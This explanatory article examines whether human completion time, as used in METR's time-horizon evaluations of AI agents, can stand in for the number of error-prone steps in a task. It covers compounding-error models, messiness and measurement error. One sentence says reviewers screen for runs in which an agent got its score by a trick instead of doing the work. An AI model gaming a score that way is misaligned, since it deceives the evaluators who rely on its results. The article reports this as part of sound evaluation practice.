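# Human completion time as a proxy for the number of steps in an AI agent's task

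## What does it mean to measure an agent's task in human minutes?

In AI agent evaluation, the length of a task is the time a skilled person needs to complete it. This convention comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests how much AI systems can do on their own, and is the basis for statements such as "this model has a time horizon of two hours". Researchers use these figures to track progress from year to year and to argue about reliability, on the assumption that a longer task has more steps and each step is a chance to fail. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) already linked task length to steps, explaining its choice of measure by the observation that agents seem to have more trouble stringing together long sequences of actions than carrying out single steps. Whether minutes can stand in for a count of steps depends first on what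 METR's minutes measure.

A language model only produces text. To turn it into an agent, engineers put it inside a scaffold, which is software that gives the model a task description, runs the commands it writes and returns the results. Each command or tool call is an action. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that set out METR's method, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) used a basic scaffold for most models. The model writes a single command in Python or Bash (a language for operating a computer by text), the scaffold runs it and returns the output, and the loop repeats until the model submits an answer or uses up its budget. For one model, OpenAI's o1, they used a more elaborate scaffold. The model drafts a plan, proposes three commands that follow the plan and three that ignore it, and scores all six twice. The scaffold then runs the command with the best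 average score, so the six proposals add only one action to the count.

### From stopwatch to horizon

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A person takes 3 seconds to pick the shell script out of a list of four file names, and 9 minutes to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. A 56-minute task is to write a Python script that converts data from one format to another, inferring the conversion rules from example files. An 8-hour task is to make a program that tests trading methods on past data run 30 times faster by writing code for a graphics processor.

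METR arrives at a figure like 56 minutes by paying professionals, whom it calls baseliners, to attempt the task and timing them. The baseliners have about five years of relevant experience on average and work in the same computer environment as the agent. METR records their screens to prevent cheating and pays them bonuses for succeeding and for beating other baseliners' times. They have no history with the project, so METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer and warns that someone who already knows the project would be faster.

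The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. Suppose three baseliners succeed after 30, 45 and 130 minutes. The cube root of the product is 56 minutes, while the ordinary average is 68. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because completion times are roughly log-normal, meaning that a few people take several times as long as the rest, and because it predicted the agents' success better than the ordinary mean did. A fourth baseliner who gave up after two hours would not change the 56 minutes. Leaving out failed attempts lowers the task ratings. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), found that counting them would raise the models' horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

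Some task lengths are estimates or fixed time limits rather than measured completion times. In the 2025 suite, 148 tasks had human baselines, and researchers estimated the time for another 21. Seven machine learning research tasks count as eight hours because METR gave people eight hours to reach the best score they could. For tasks that take a few seconds, METR had its own employees answer in a purpose-built web application, because the usual set-up adds seconds or tens of seconds of overhead.

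METR also has a rule for what counts as a single task. On its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR explains that a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could divide them up. A long task in this sense is harder to split. METR's example is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

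The agent then attempts the same task several times, about eight in the 2025 paper and six in METR's current practice. A program scores each attempt, and a threshold, set to match human performance, turns the score into success or failure. Reviewers also look for runs in which the agent got its score by a trick instead of doing the work. With the results for all tasks in hand, METR fits one curve per agent:

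p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the predicted chance that the agent completes the task, and t is the task length, which is 56 minutes in the example. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The agent's time horizon h is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%, since log h − log t is zero when t equals h, and σ(0) is one half. The agent's slope β sets how steeply the predicted chance falls as tasks get longer. METR picks the h and β that best fit the agent's whole record, and it gives each task in a family of n similar tasks a weight of 1/√n so that large families do not dominate the fit.

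With natural logarithms, the formula can be written in terms of odds as p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β, so each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by 2^β. Kwa and colleagues report that the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time is between a sixth and a quarter of its 50% horizon. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so β is between roughly 0.8 and 1. The model o1 had a horizon of about 39 minutes in their data. If β is 1, its odds of success on the 56-minute task are 39/56, or about 0.7, which is a predicted success rate of 41%. The same calculation gives 81% for the 9-minute task.

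METR's formula fixes a task's difficulty beforehand, as the logarithm of the human time, and estimates only the agent's ability. Item response theory, the branch of statistics behind many school and aptitude tests, instead estimates a question's difficulty from who gets it right. METR's curve therefore assumes that human time orders tasks by their difficulty for machines, and that each doubling of that time divides an agent's odds of success by the same factor. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) relaxed the second assumption with data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models, letting difficulty be any smooth function of human time. Difficulty came out close to linear in log time over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. An agent therefore needs a much smaller gain in ability to go from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes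 to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Short descriptions of the horizon often wrongly define it as the longest task a model can complete. The research organisation Epoch AI republishes the figures on its page *METR Time Horizons*, which gives this definition at the top and the correct account, with the fitted curve, further down. A model's horizon can be much shorter than the longest task it completes. OpenAI's model o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes but completed several tasks that take people more than four hours.

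### Minutes, running time, actions and decisions

The phrase "a two-hour task" invites confusion between four quantities, and only the first of them enters METR's formula.

Human minutes (t) describe a task by how long it takes the people METR hires, not by how long the agent works on it. METR says a time horizon measures the difficulty of a task rather than the length of time an agent can act autonomously.

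An agent's running time is how long it works on a task. METR does not publish exact running times, because they vary with the company that hosts the model and the details of the set-up, but it says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent may finish a task that takes a person two hours in a small fraction of that time.

An agent's actions can be counted in the record of its run. In the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, a METR researcher and one of Kwa's co-authors, estimated that agents take roughly 10 to 50 actions on the longer tasks, with a great deal of reasoning before each, under a limit of about 8 million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). But the count depends on habits that have little to do with the task. Kwa and colleagues describe a run in which OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote a script by sending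 a separate command for every line, while its successor o1-preview edited files efficiently on the same task. GPT-4o's extra commands raised the number of actions but added few, if any, new choices about what the script should do.

N is the number of error-prone decisions in a task, which are the points where a wrong choice makes the whole task fail unless the agent corrects it. In one of METR's tasks, the agent has to find the tallest building in the world in 1972. In one run, GPT-4o instead searched the data for the tallest building completed in 1972, so its answer would be wrong even if the rest of the script were flawless. Counting actions would not identify this error, because it was in an ordinary line of code within an ordinary action. An action can contain several error-prone decisions or none.

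METR's procedure records t and whether the agent succeeded, but it does not count N. Interpreting a horizon as a number of steps therefore requires an assumption about the ratio r = N/t, the number of error-prone decisions per human minute. If r is the same for all tasks, a task that takes twice as many minutes has twice as many decisions, and the proxy is exact. If r varies, two tasks that take a human the same time can require very different numbers of error-prone decisions from an agent.

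Rein told the AXRP podcast that one intuition for what the horizon captures is the number of actions a task requires, but that this is hard to pin down and "mushy". He also gave an example where minutes and actions don't seem to match. One of METR's hardest tasks is to find a collision, two inputs with the same output, in a modified version of MD5, an old algorithm for computing digital fingerprints of data. Most of the work is knowing the published attacks and seeing how to adapt one, and Rein said the task depends more on expertise than on long chains of action. The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, raised a related worry. A simple differential equation may take people who can solve it about as long as 67 times 34 takes people who can multiply, yet most would call the equation harder. Rein replied that METR wants to factor expertise out, because other benchmarks already test knowledge and the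 horizon is meant to measure something closer to agency. If that works, the remaining minutes should track the amount of work in a task better than its intellectual difficulty, but Rein called the matter an open question.

### Where the idea came from

The idea of sorting tasks by duration is older than METR's measurements. Kwa and colleagues trace it to two 2020 reports, Joseph Carlsmith's *How much computational power does it take to match the human brain?* and Ajeya Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines*, which related the computing power used to train a model to the "effective horizon length" of the tasks an AI would have to perform to transform the world. In 2023, Richard Ngo's *Clarifying and predicting AGI* proposed grading AI systems directly by human time. His "one-month AGI" outperforms most knowledgeable people who have a month of working hours, about 167, for the task. The month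 limits the human's time, and the AI has to do better than the human across most kinds of work. METR instead uses human time to describe the length of a task, measures how often the AI succeeds, and covers only software and research tasks. Kwa and colleagues point out that an AI with a one-month horizon in their sense need not be a one-month AGI in Ngo's.

### Where the measurement stands

The 2025 paper put the horizon of GPT-2, released in 2019, at 2 seconds and that of o3 at 110 minutes, with the horizon doubling about every seven months in between. The newest models are now near the limit of what METR's tasks can measure. Cotra, who now works at METR, reported in March 2026 (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*) that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours and that its successor Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12. The 95% confidence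 interval for the second figure ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. She said the interval was wide because the suite has few very long tasks, so the best models come close to exhausting it, and because the human times for long tasks are more often guesses.

On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a value of "at least 16 hours", as the technology news site The Decoder reported that month in *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. METR included a notice on its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current task suite. The figure is best taken as a lower bound, because the model was too capable for the suite to measure accurately.

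METR has since added tasks that would take people far longer than any in the original suite, as well as more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026), covers public models and their bearing on AI research. The second half of its title describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, but models lagged on work that calls for judgment. METR's staff found none of the evaluations that the models designed useful.

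OpenAI now uses the same measure for its own research. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents had a success rate of 46% on tasks that would take a person an estimated two to four hours and 35% on tasks of four to eight hours, up from 23% and 13% in March. As tasks get longer, their human completion times depend more on someone's judgment and less on timing people.

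## Why would a task that takes a person longer hold more chances to fail?

Agents fail more often on tasks that take people longer. The usual explanation is that longer tasks have more steps, and each step is another chance to fail. The LessWrong post *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* gives a simple version of this argument, in which long tasks take people longer because they contain many steps, and a language model, whose output is partly random, makes a critical error at one of them.

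The argument has four premises: a task consists of subtasks; a task that takes a person longer contains more of them, because each takes some time; an agent can fail at any subtask; and one failure that the agent does not repair makes the whole task fail. In METR's 56-minute data-conversion task, for example, a programmer would look through the example files, infer a conversion rule for each field, write the code and run it on the examples. If an agent infers a wrong rule for one field and never notices, its output is wrong even if the rest of the script is correct.

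METR built part of its task suite on the idea that work consists of subtasks. Kwa and colleagues observed that professional work partly consists of single steps shorter than a minute, and wrote 66 tasks, which they call software atomic actions, that each isolate one such step. In one, the agent decides which team at a company should investigate an alert, and in another it completes a single word of code.

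The premise about failure only concerns mistakes that the agent does not repair. Very few of METR's tasks penalize a single mistake, and an agent that writes faulty code can usually rewrite it. Kwa and colleagues read a sample of failed runs and found that GPT-4 1106, a 2023 version of GPT-4, got stuck repeating a failed action in 12 of 31 runs, while o1 did so in only 2 of 32. An agent that gets better at noticing and correcting its mistakes has a lower error rate per decision (ε), even if it makes as many mistakes as before.

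People who make this argument differ in how literally they take human time as a count of steps. Rein, who offered the number of actions as an intuition for what METR measures, told AXRP that he expects human time and the number of actions to be correlated, but that actions are probably harder to estimate. Sourbut (2026), in *A (Slightly) Mechanistic Theory for Exponentially Increasing AI Time Horizons?*, goes further, treating human time as a noisy estimate of the number of "somewhat challenging requirements" in a task. He models each task as a random draw of subtasks from a large pool. Because subtasks vary in length, a task with a few long ones can take more time than a task with many short ones, but on average tasks with more subtasks take longer. *5 hypotheses for why models fail on long tasks*, by a METR researcher, calls the argument "definitely part of the explanation" but cautions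 against treating human time as proportional to an agent's steps.

### The arithmetic of compounding

The premises lead to a formula for how success falls with task length. A task of t human minutes has N error-prone decisions, and if every minute of human work contains the same number r of them, then

N = r·t

The agent gets each decision right with probability 1 − ε. If that probability is the same at every decision, whatever happened before, the chance S of getting all N right is

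S = (1 − ε)^N

For small ε, 1 − ε is almost equal to e^(−ε). Substituting this and N = r·t gives

S ≈ e^(−εrt)

At the time horizon h, S is one half. Taking logarithms gives εrh ≈ ln 2, and therefore

h ≈ ln 2/(rε) ≈ 0.69/(rε)

Suppose an agent gets one decision in a hundred wrong, so ε is 1%. Its chance of getting 69 decisions right in a row is 0.99^69, which is almost exactly 50%. If people make one such decision every two minutes, 69 decisions take them 138 minutes, which is the agent's time horizon.

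A second agent is ten times as reliable, with ε at 0.1%, but works on tasks where people make five decisions a minute. It can make about 690 decisions before its chance of success drops to one half, and people make that many in 138 minutes. Both agents therefore have the same horizon, and their success rates are nearly the same at other task lengths too. The table adds a third agent that gets one decision in ten wrong, on tasks where people make only one decision every 20 minutes.

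| Error rate per decision (ε) | Decisions per human minute (r) | Success on a 40-minute task | Success on a 140-minute task | Success on a 240-minute task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05 (one every 20 minutes) | 81% | 48% | 28% |
| 1% | 0.5 (one every 2 minutes) | 82% | 49% | 30% |
| 0.1% | 5 | 82% | 50% | 30% |

The three agents' success rates differ by at most two percentage points, although their error rates differ by a factor of a hundred. Data on success against human completion time therefore determine only the product rε. This product is the hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next human minute given no failure so far, and it is 0.5% per minute for all three agents.

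The same calculation works for real agents if the premises hold for them. The horizons in the 2025 paper, 39 minutes for o1 and 110 minutes for o3, imply hazard rates of about 1.8% and 0.6% per human minute. If the tasks held the same decisions for both models, o3's error rate per decision was 2.8 times lower than o1's, whatever the value of r, the number of decisions per human minute. The error rates themselves are unknown because they depend on r. For example, o1 would have got 3.6% of its decisions wrong at one decision every two minutes, but 0.36% at five decisions a minute.

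The formula also implies that h is finite for any agent with an error rate above zero. The LessWrong post reaches the same conclusion: if each step carries any chance of an unrecoverable error, the probability of success tends to zero as tasks get longer, so no system can have an infinite time horizon. Kwa and colleagues argue that a future artificial general intelligence would have one. If it could complete every task that human experts can, and did so with a success rate of at least 80%, for instance, its 80% horizon would be infinite by definition. The two sources disagree over whether such a system could keep its chance of an unrepaired error from building up over very long tasks. To match experts at every task length, an AI would have to repair its mistakes more thoroughly as tasks got longer, which would break the assumption of a constant ε.

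A chain-of-steps model still makes sense if the error rate varies between decisions. Ududec, in *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, a talk about METR's data, divides a task into n necessary steps and gives each step its own probability of going well enough, given that the earlier steps did. The probability of success is the product of these conditional probabilities, as it is for any sequence of events, independent or not. The simple formula is the special case where all the probabilities are equal and n is proportional to human time.

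Ududec's version lets the combined effect of the steps grow as a power of task length instead of in proportion to it. With METR's curve, certain groups of models do better or worse than predicted on the same tasks. Ududec's version removed this pattern, but a similar one among groups of tasks remained, and he does not know why. Some tasks may share something other than length that affects how well agents do.

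### Ord's half-life

The best-known version of the argument counts human minutes instead of decisions. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Radioactive atoms likewise have the same chance of decaying in every minute, however long they have lasted. An agent's 50% time horizon is then its half-life, measured in human minutes. The formula above gives the same curve, with rε as the constant chance per minute.

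If the hazard rate is constant, doubling the length of a task squares an agent's chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing one eight-hour task has a 25% chance of finishing two in a row, so it can't do sixteen hours of work as reliably as eight.

It also lets researchers calculate horizons for success rates that METR cannot measure directly. In the web version of the essay, published by the research organisation Forethought (2025), the 80% horizon is about 1/3 of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon 1/7, the 99% horizon 1/70 and the 99.9% horizon 1/700. For Claude Opus 4.5, whose 50% horizon is about five hours, this would mean 100 minutes at 80%, about 43 minutes at 90%, just over 4 minutes at 99% and 26 seconds at 99.9%. The web version also shows that, for a survival curve of any shape, the horizons at all success rates lengthen by the same factor if and only if the hazard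 rate falls by that factor at every point of a task. METR found that the 50% and 80% horizons doubled at about the same pace, so on this account the improvement in models from 2019 to 2025 was a halving of the hazard rate about every seven months.

Ord tested his proposal by drawing exponential curves over METR's results for six agents. Overall they fitted about as well as METR's curves, better for some agents and worse for others. He considered the exponential curve more likely because it has one adjustable number per agent, while METR's has two. He also compared the 80% horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 15 minutes, with its 50% horizon of 59 minutes. The ratio is 0.25, while a constant hazard rate predicts 0.32, and he attributed the difference to noise. Ord called his results "merely suggestive" and asked for a formal comparison of the curves. Hamilton (2026) later made one, which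 convinced Ord that an agent's hazard rate falls as a task goes on.

Even a perfect exponential fit would not show that longer tasks have proportionally more decisions. The curve depends on rε, the number of decisions per minute times the chance of error on each, so it would look the same if long tasks had fewer decisions per minute but a proportionally higher chance of error on each. Ord takes the fit as indirect evidence that tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that the agents of 2025 were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

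Human baseliners succeeded about 50% of the time on tasks of an hour and a half and still more than 20% of the time at 12 hours, which is much better than a constant hazard rate would predict. Ord suggests that people may be better than agents at fixing subtasks that went wrong earlier. He also points out that the human curve combines people of different ability. Even if each person had a constant hazard rate, the weaker ones would fail early and the stronger ones would account for most of the successes on long tasks, so the combined curve would fall more slowly. Both explanations assume that the human curve is accurate, but Kwa and colleagues have doubts about it because their pay scheme encouraged baseliners to give up early and move on to another task.

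### What counts as one step

The size of a step does not affect the success curve. If we split each of the N decisions into m smaller ones, each with a success rate of (1 − ε)^(1/m), the chance of getting them all right is still (1 − ε)^N. Ord's example is a 60-minute task, which can also be seen as six 10-minute tasks, or as one 20-minute task and forty 1-minute tasks. An agent with a half-life of 60 minutes succeeds on a 20-minute task 79% of the time and on a 1-minute task 98.9% of the time. Its chance of completing the 20-minute task and all forty 1-minute tasks is therefore 0.79 × 0.989^40, or about 50%, the same as for the 60-minute task.

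Reliability per step depends on step size. The agent with a 60-minute half-life is 89% reliable per step if a step is ten minutes of human work, and 98.9% reliable if a step is one minute. Anyone who assumes 99% reliability per step and works out how many minutes an agent can work has therefore assumed a value of r, perhaps without noticing. At 99% per step, the agent has an even chance of completing 69 steps. Those steps would take a person under six minutes at five seconds each, or eleven and a half hours at ten minutes each. Ududec leaves the definition of a step open and says he is not sure what a step would correspond to in a model's text.

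Kwa and colleagues' data allow a rough check for one kind of step. GPT-4o got 98% of the software atomic actions right, and METR aimed for actions that take a person 2 to 15 seconds. With a 2% error rate, an agent has an even chance of getting through 34 steps, which would take a person between one and nine minutes. GPT-4o's measured horizon was about nine minutes. This is only weak evidence that a task works like a chain of steps that can each fail, because the nine-minute estimate is itself partly based on the single-step results. The check doesn't work for o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes, because it got practically all of the single steps right. Any errors it makes on them are too rare to measure with 66 tasks.

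An error rate of 2% per step can also mean two different things. In Ord's account, the agent can do every subtask but has a small chance of failing each time. In Sourbut's, the hazard rate mainly stands for the fraction of subtasks in the pool that the agent cannot yet do. With either meaning, the agent's average success rate halves every 34 subtasks, but the effect of retrying the same task differs. An agent that fails at random will succeed on some attempts, so trying again helps, while an agent that lacks a required skill will fail every time. Sourbut allows for subtasks in between, which an agent manages on some attempts, and most real agents probably fail in both ways.

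### Does expertise count as steps?

On AXRP, Filan compared a multiplication and a differential equation that take equally long for the people who can do them. The comparison tests whether human time reflects the number of subtasks. Multiplying 67 by 34 on paper takes four single-digit products, some carrying and an addition. Solving a simple separable equation means moving the variables to opposite sides, integrating both sides and rearranging the result. The multiplication arguably has more steps, although it is easier. Filan worried that METR's method compresses the range of difficulty, because it times only people who can do the task.

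The compression happens because completion time doesn't include the time a person spent acquiring the knowledge they use. Someone who solves the equation in two minutes learned calculus years earlier. The knowledge a task requires therefore affects ε in the formula but not N. An agent is almost certain to fail at a decision that depends on calculus unless it knows calculus, in which case the risk is close to zero.

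Rein replies that METR wants to leave expertise out of its measure. Models can answer doctoral-level science questions in GPQA, a test Rein worked on, and solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, yet they have struggled with errands only slightly harder than booking a flight. METR chose human time to capture this second kind of difficulty. This is a good reason for METR's choice, but it supports reading minutes as steps only if agents already have the expertise that the tasks require. Filan's example of arithmetic and calculus is a weak objection here, because current models know both.

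METR's hash-collision task is a harder case. In Rein's view, it depends more on expertise than on taking many actions. Suppose such a task has one crucial choice, which an agent gets right half the time, and 20 routine decisions, each with a 0.1% chance of error. The agent would succeed 49% of the time, about as often as on a task with 700 of these routine decisions and no crucial choice. If both tasks take people six hours, METR gives them the same length, and the success rates don't show that one has 21 decisions and the other 700.

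This matters more if long tasks require more expertise than short ones, and METR's rules may make that so. A long METR task must not divide easily into short ones, and *5 hypotheses* suggests that this may favour tasks that need specialised knowledge, such as those in cryptography and machine learning. Longer tasks would then be harder for agents partly because they require more expertise. *5 hypotheses* treats this as unlikely for METR's suite, since models seem to know a lot about these fields, but as a possible explanation for much of the trouble agents have with long tasks elsewhere.

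Filan suggested a way to count steps without using completion time, based on work by his former colleague Cassidy Laidlaw on deep reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. The method starts with an agent that acts at random and finds its best action at each point, assuming it acts at random afterwards. It then finds the best action assuming the agent follows that improved behaviour afterwards, and so on. Filan said the number of rounds needed is a good predictor of how well a learning program will do, though he stressed that he remembered little of the paper. The method needs an environment with a fixed reward, so it would not help with tasks whose goal is vague, but it does measure how much each choice depends on later ones, which completion time does not.

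### Other reasons longer tasks might be harder

Human time could also fail to track the number of decisions for reasons other than expertise. Sourbut notes that long tasks may contain more repetition or more alternative routes to the goal, either of which would make them easier than their length suggests. They may also require more planning to order the subtasks correctly, which would make them harder.

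Three more explanations in *5 hypotheses* also describe ways long tasks can be harder without having more steps. Long tasks are often less well defined and call for taste, which models seem to lack. They are also less like the short tasks an agent probably trained on, and seeing its own earlier mistakes may make it more likely to make others. Finally, they require the agent to manage time and computing resources, and models tend to persist with failing approaches. All three raise the error rate per decision as tasks get longer.

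The author also objects that models have different time horizons in different domains. If people always made the same number of decisions per hour and an agent had a single error rate, its horizon would be the same for every kind of work. So either r or ε must vary between domains, and we cannot determine which from the horizons alone.

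## How well does human time predict which tasks agents fail?

Across METR's whole suite, human time predicts the average success of AI agents well, but it is a much weaker guide to whether a particular agent will fail a particular task. For each task in the 2025 suite, Kwa and colleagues plotted the average success rate of all the models they tested against the logarithm of the human time. The points lie close to a straight line that falls by 7 percentage points with each doubling of task length. The line accounts for about four fifths of the variation in average success among tasks (R² is 0.83 in the figure's caption and about 0.80 in the text).

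The averages don't show how individual models behave. A task that half of the models always solve and the other half never solve has an average of 50%, and so does a task that every model solves on half of its attempts. The plot also covers task lengths from about a second to many hours, which raises R². The LessWrong post *How to game the METR plot* argued that the line fits well only because of the software atomic actions, one-step tasks that take people less than a minute. When a commenter repeated the calculation without them, the slope hardly changed, at 7.6 points per doubling, but R² fell to 0.51.

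A commenter from METR replied that a narrower range of lengths lowers R² even when the trend is real. If every task took people 47 minutes, length could not account for any of the differences between tasks, and R² would be zero. They added that METR wrote the short tasks partly for this reason, and that adding them would have lowered R² if models were no better at short tasks than at long ones. This is a fair defence of the trend, and the unchanged slope supports it. But the R² of 0.83 is a poor guide to tasks longer than a minute, which are the ones people argue about. Length accounts for about five times as much variation as everything else combined when R² is 0.83, but only about as much when it is 0.51.

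### Tasks of the same length

The scatter is easiest to see near a model's horizon, where METR's curve predicts a success rate of about 50%. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third of the tasks, failed on every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on each attempt at every task, six attempts would all have the same result on only about 3% of the tasks.

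Fithian and his co-author Drew Nguyen found the same pattern across METR's data. If success rates follow a curve like METR's and repeated runs of a task are independent, about 60% of the sets of runs should be unanimous, meaning all successes or all failures, because many tasks are far shorter or far longer than a model's horizon. The actual share was 83%.

The most natural explanation for the agreement between runs is that tasks of the same length differ in how hard they are for an agent. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026), which uses this agreement to infer how the risk of failure changes during a task, points out another possible cause. Runs that METR launches together share infrastructure, and a model may produce nearly the same output each time. Such runs would agree more often than independent ones even if tasks of the same length were equally hard.

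If difficulty is the main cause, the differences between tasks must be large. In the formula S ≈ e^(−εrt), two tasks of the same length have different success rates only if rε differs. For an agent to succeed 90% of the time on one task and 10% on the other, rε must be about 22 times as high for the harder task (ln 0.1 divided by ln 0.9). Either tasks that take people the same time contain very different numbers of error-prone decisions, or the decisions differ greatly in difficulty. The agent might also lack a skill that the harder task requires.

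Models also tend to struggle with the same tasks. Kwa and colleagues calculated how far each model's success rate on each task departed from the rate METR's curve predicts. These departures had an average correlation of 0.38 between models, compared with about 0.7 for the success rates themselves. A task that is harder for one model than its human completion time suggests is therefore often harder for others too, so human time misses some of what makes tasks difficult for models in general.

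### Messiness

Kwa and colleagues suspected that messiness explains part of the difficulty that human time doesn't capture. They listed 16 properties that are common in real work and rare in benchmarks, such as a novel situation, a limited resource that the agent can use up, no way to check the answer during the run, and several processes to coordinate in real time. A task's messiness score is the number of these properties it has, as recorded by two contractors and a researcher. The average score was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

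Among tasks of equal length, each extra point of messiness lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points, roughly as much as doubling the task length does in the plot of averages. Messiness explained a quarter of the variation that length did not (R² of 0.25). The researchers warn that the effect may be exaggerated, because they chose properties they expected to be hard for the models of the time. Messier tasks also tend to take people longer, so some of the apparent effect of length may come from messiness.

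The number of steps is not one of the 16 properties. Two of the tasks that were hardest for their length require the agent to work out a hidden function while limiting its queries. Such a task may contain no more decisions than an ordinary programming task of the same length. But the agent has fewer chances to check its guesses, so it corrects fewer of its mistakes and has a higher error rate per decision.

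### Estimating difficulty from the agents' results

METR's curve gives all tasks of the same length the same difficulty. Fithian and Nguyen dropped this assumption and estimated each task's difficulty θ from the models' results:

θ = f(log t) + u + v

Here f is a smooth function of human time that is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, u is a deviation shared by a family of similar tasks, and v is the task's own deviation. A model's odds of success depend on the gap between its ability and the task's difficulty, θ. On all 12 measures, the resulting curves predicted success on task families left out of the fit better than the simpler curve did. Human time predicts θ well over the whole suite but poorly between 2 and 30 minutes, so knowing that a task takes a person 25 minutes instead of 5 helps little in predicting whether an agent will fail it.

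Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, also let tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and concluded that METR's 80% horizons are too long by about a factor of ten. According to Moss, METR's horizons describe tasks of middling difficulty for their length. Suppose that, at some length, an agent solves half of the tasks 95% of the time and the other half 35% of the time. Its success rate is 76% on a task of middling difficulty, halfway between the two groups in log odds, but only 65% on a randomly chosen task. Someone who gives an agent whatever work comes up would get the lower rate, and would have to choose much shorter tasks to reach 80%.

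Alexander Barry, who analyses time-horizon data for METR, replied in a comment that METR's curve already accounts for most of this. The curve has no separate term for differences in difficulty, so its fitted slope should reflect them. Barry also objected that Moss's estimate of those differences includes errors in the researchers' guesses of human time. The first reply seems right, because METR fits its curve to the results on easy and hard tasks together. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) is also evidence against a tenfold error. Other plausible curves mostly gave recent models longer 80% horizons, by up to a factor of two. The dispute is about METR's 80% figures, and both sides accept that tasks of the same length vary in difficulty.

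*BRIDGE* (2026) also supports human time as a predictor, with evidence from several benchmarks outside METR's suite. It applied item response theory to models' results and found that a task's estimated difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Researchers can use this relationship to estimate, from models' results alone, how long people would need for a task. The horizon calculated this way doubles about every six months, close to METR's trend.

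### Other kinds of work

The relationship does not hold on every benchmark. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025), researchers fitted the same kind of curve to nine existing benchmarks. They excluded a benchmark if, for more than half of the models, doubling the task length raised the odds of failure by a factor of less than 1.28, because they considered the link too weak for a time horizon to be meaningful. On METR's own tasks, the average factor is about 1.8. If an agent succeeds 50% of the time at a given task length, doubling the length lowers its success rate to 35% with a factor of 1.8, but only to 44% with a factor of 1.28.

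Human time was clearly a poor predictor of success on questions about videos. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on videos shorter than two minutes and 67% on videos of half an hour to an hour. METR suspects that longer videos do not require more basic steps, since a question about a long film may still depend on only a few moments in it. METR then tested GPT-4o-mini on another benchmark, counting only the length of the parts needed to answer each question, and length still made little or no difference. The price of freelance programming jobs also failed to predict which ones o1 could do.

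Video length and price are only substitutes for human time, though. A person can skip through an hour-long film, and METR could not find human completion times for these questions. GPQA, a test of doctoral-level science questions, provides more relevant evidence because people were timed answering its questions. Human time seemed to predict the failures of GPT-4 Turbo but had little relation to those of the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPQA has few questions and a narrow range of times, so METR treats the result as noisy. According to Fithian, a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues found that human time was a poor predictor of AI success on a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

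METR's rule makes sense for measuring horizons, but it excludes benchmarks where human time barely predicts success. Agreement among the remaining benchmarks is therefore weaker evidence that human time predicts success in general.

### Errors in the minutes

Some of the scatter comes from errors in the human times. Typically about four people attempt each task, and in the 2025 paper only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks succeeded and counted towards the length. For the 21 tasks without a measured time, the researchers estimated one from the lengths of similar tasks or informal test runs. According to Fithian, 29% of tasks in the larger current suite have an expert's estimate instead of a measured time.

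METR estimated the size of these errors by comparing the times of people who had solved the same task, and by comparing researchers' estimates with times measured afterwards. About 80% of single attempts were within a factor of three of the task's true length, and about 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four. For a one-hour task, about four in five attempts would therefore take between 20 minutes and 3 hours. Taking the geometric mean of three successful attempts narrows the factor to about 1.8. Barry heard from someone else that, for some tasks, only 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the baseliners' average.

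Errors in recorded human times make human time look like a worse predictor than it is. If METR records a three-hour task as a one-hour task, an agent's failure on it looks like a failure on a short task, which flattens the fitted curve and lowers the 80% horizon. Errors also make the 50% horizons of the best models too long, because tasks with overestimated times are more likely to appear among the longest.

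METR tested the effect by limiting all task lengths to eight hours, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by 10 to 15%. It also added increasing amounts of artificial noise to the human times, recorded how the horizons changed, and extended the trend backwards to estimate the horizons without noise. This method lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours and 38 minutes. METR considers the result very uncertain and cannot rule out a reduction of anywhere from 0 to 60%.

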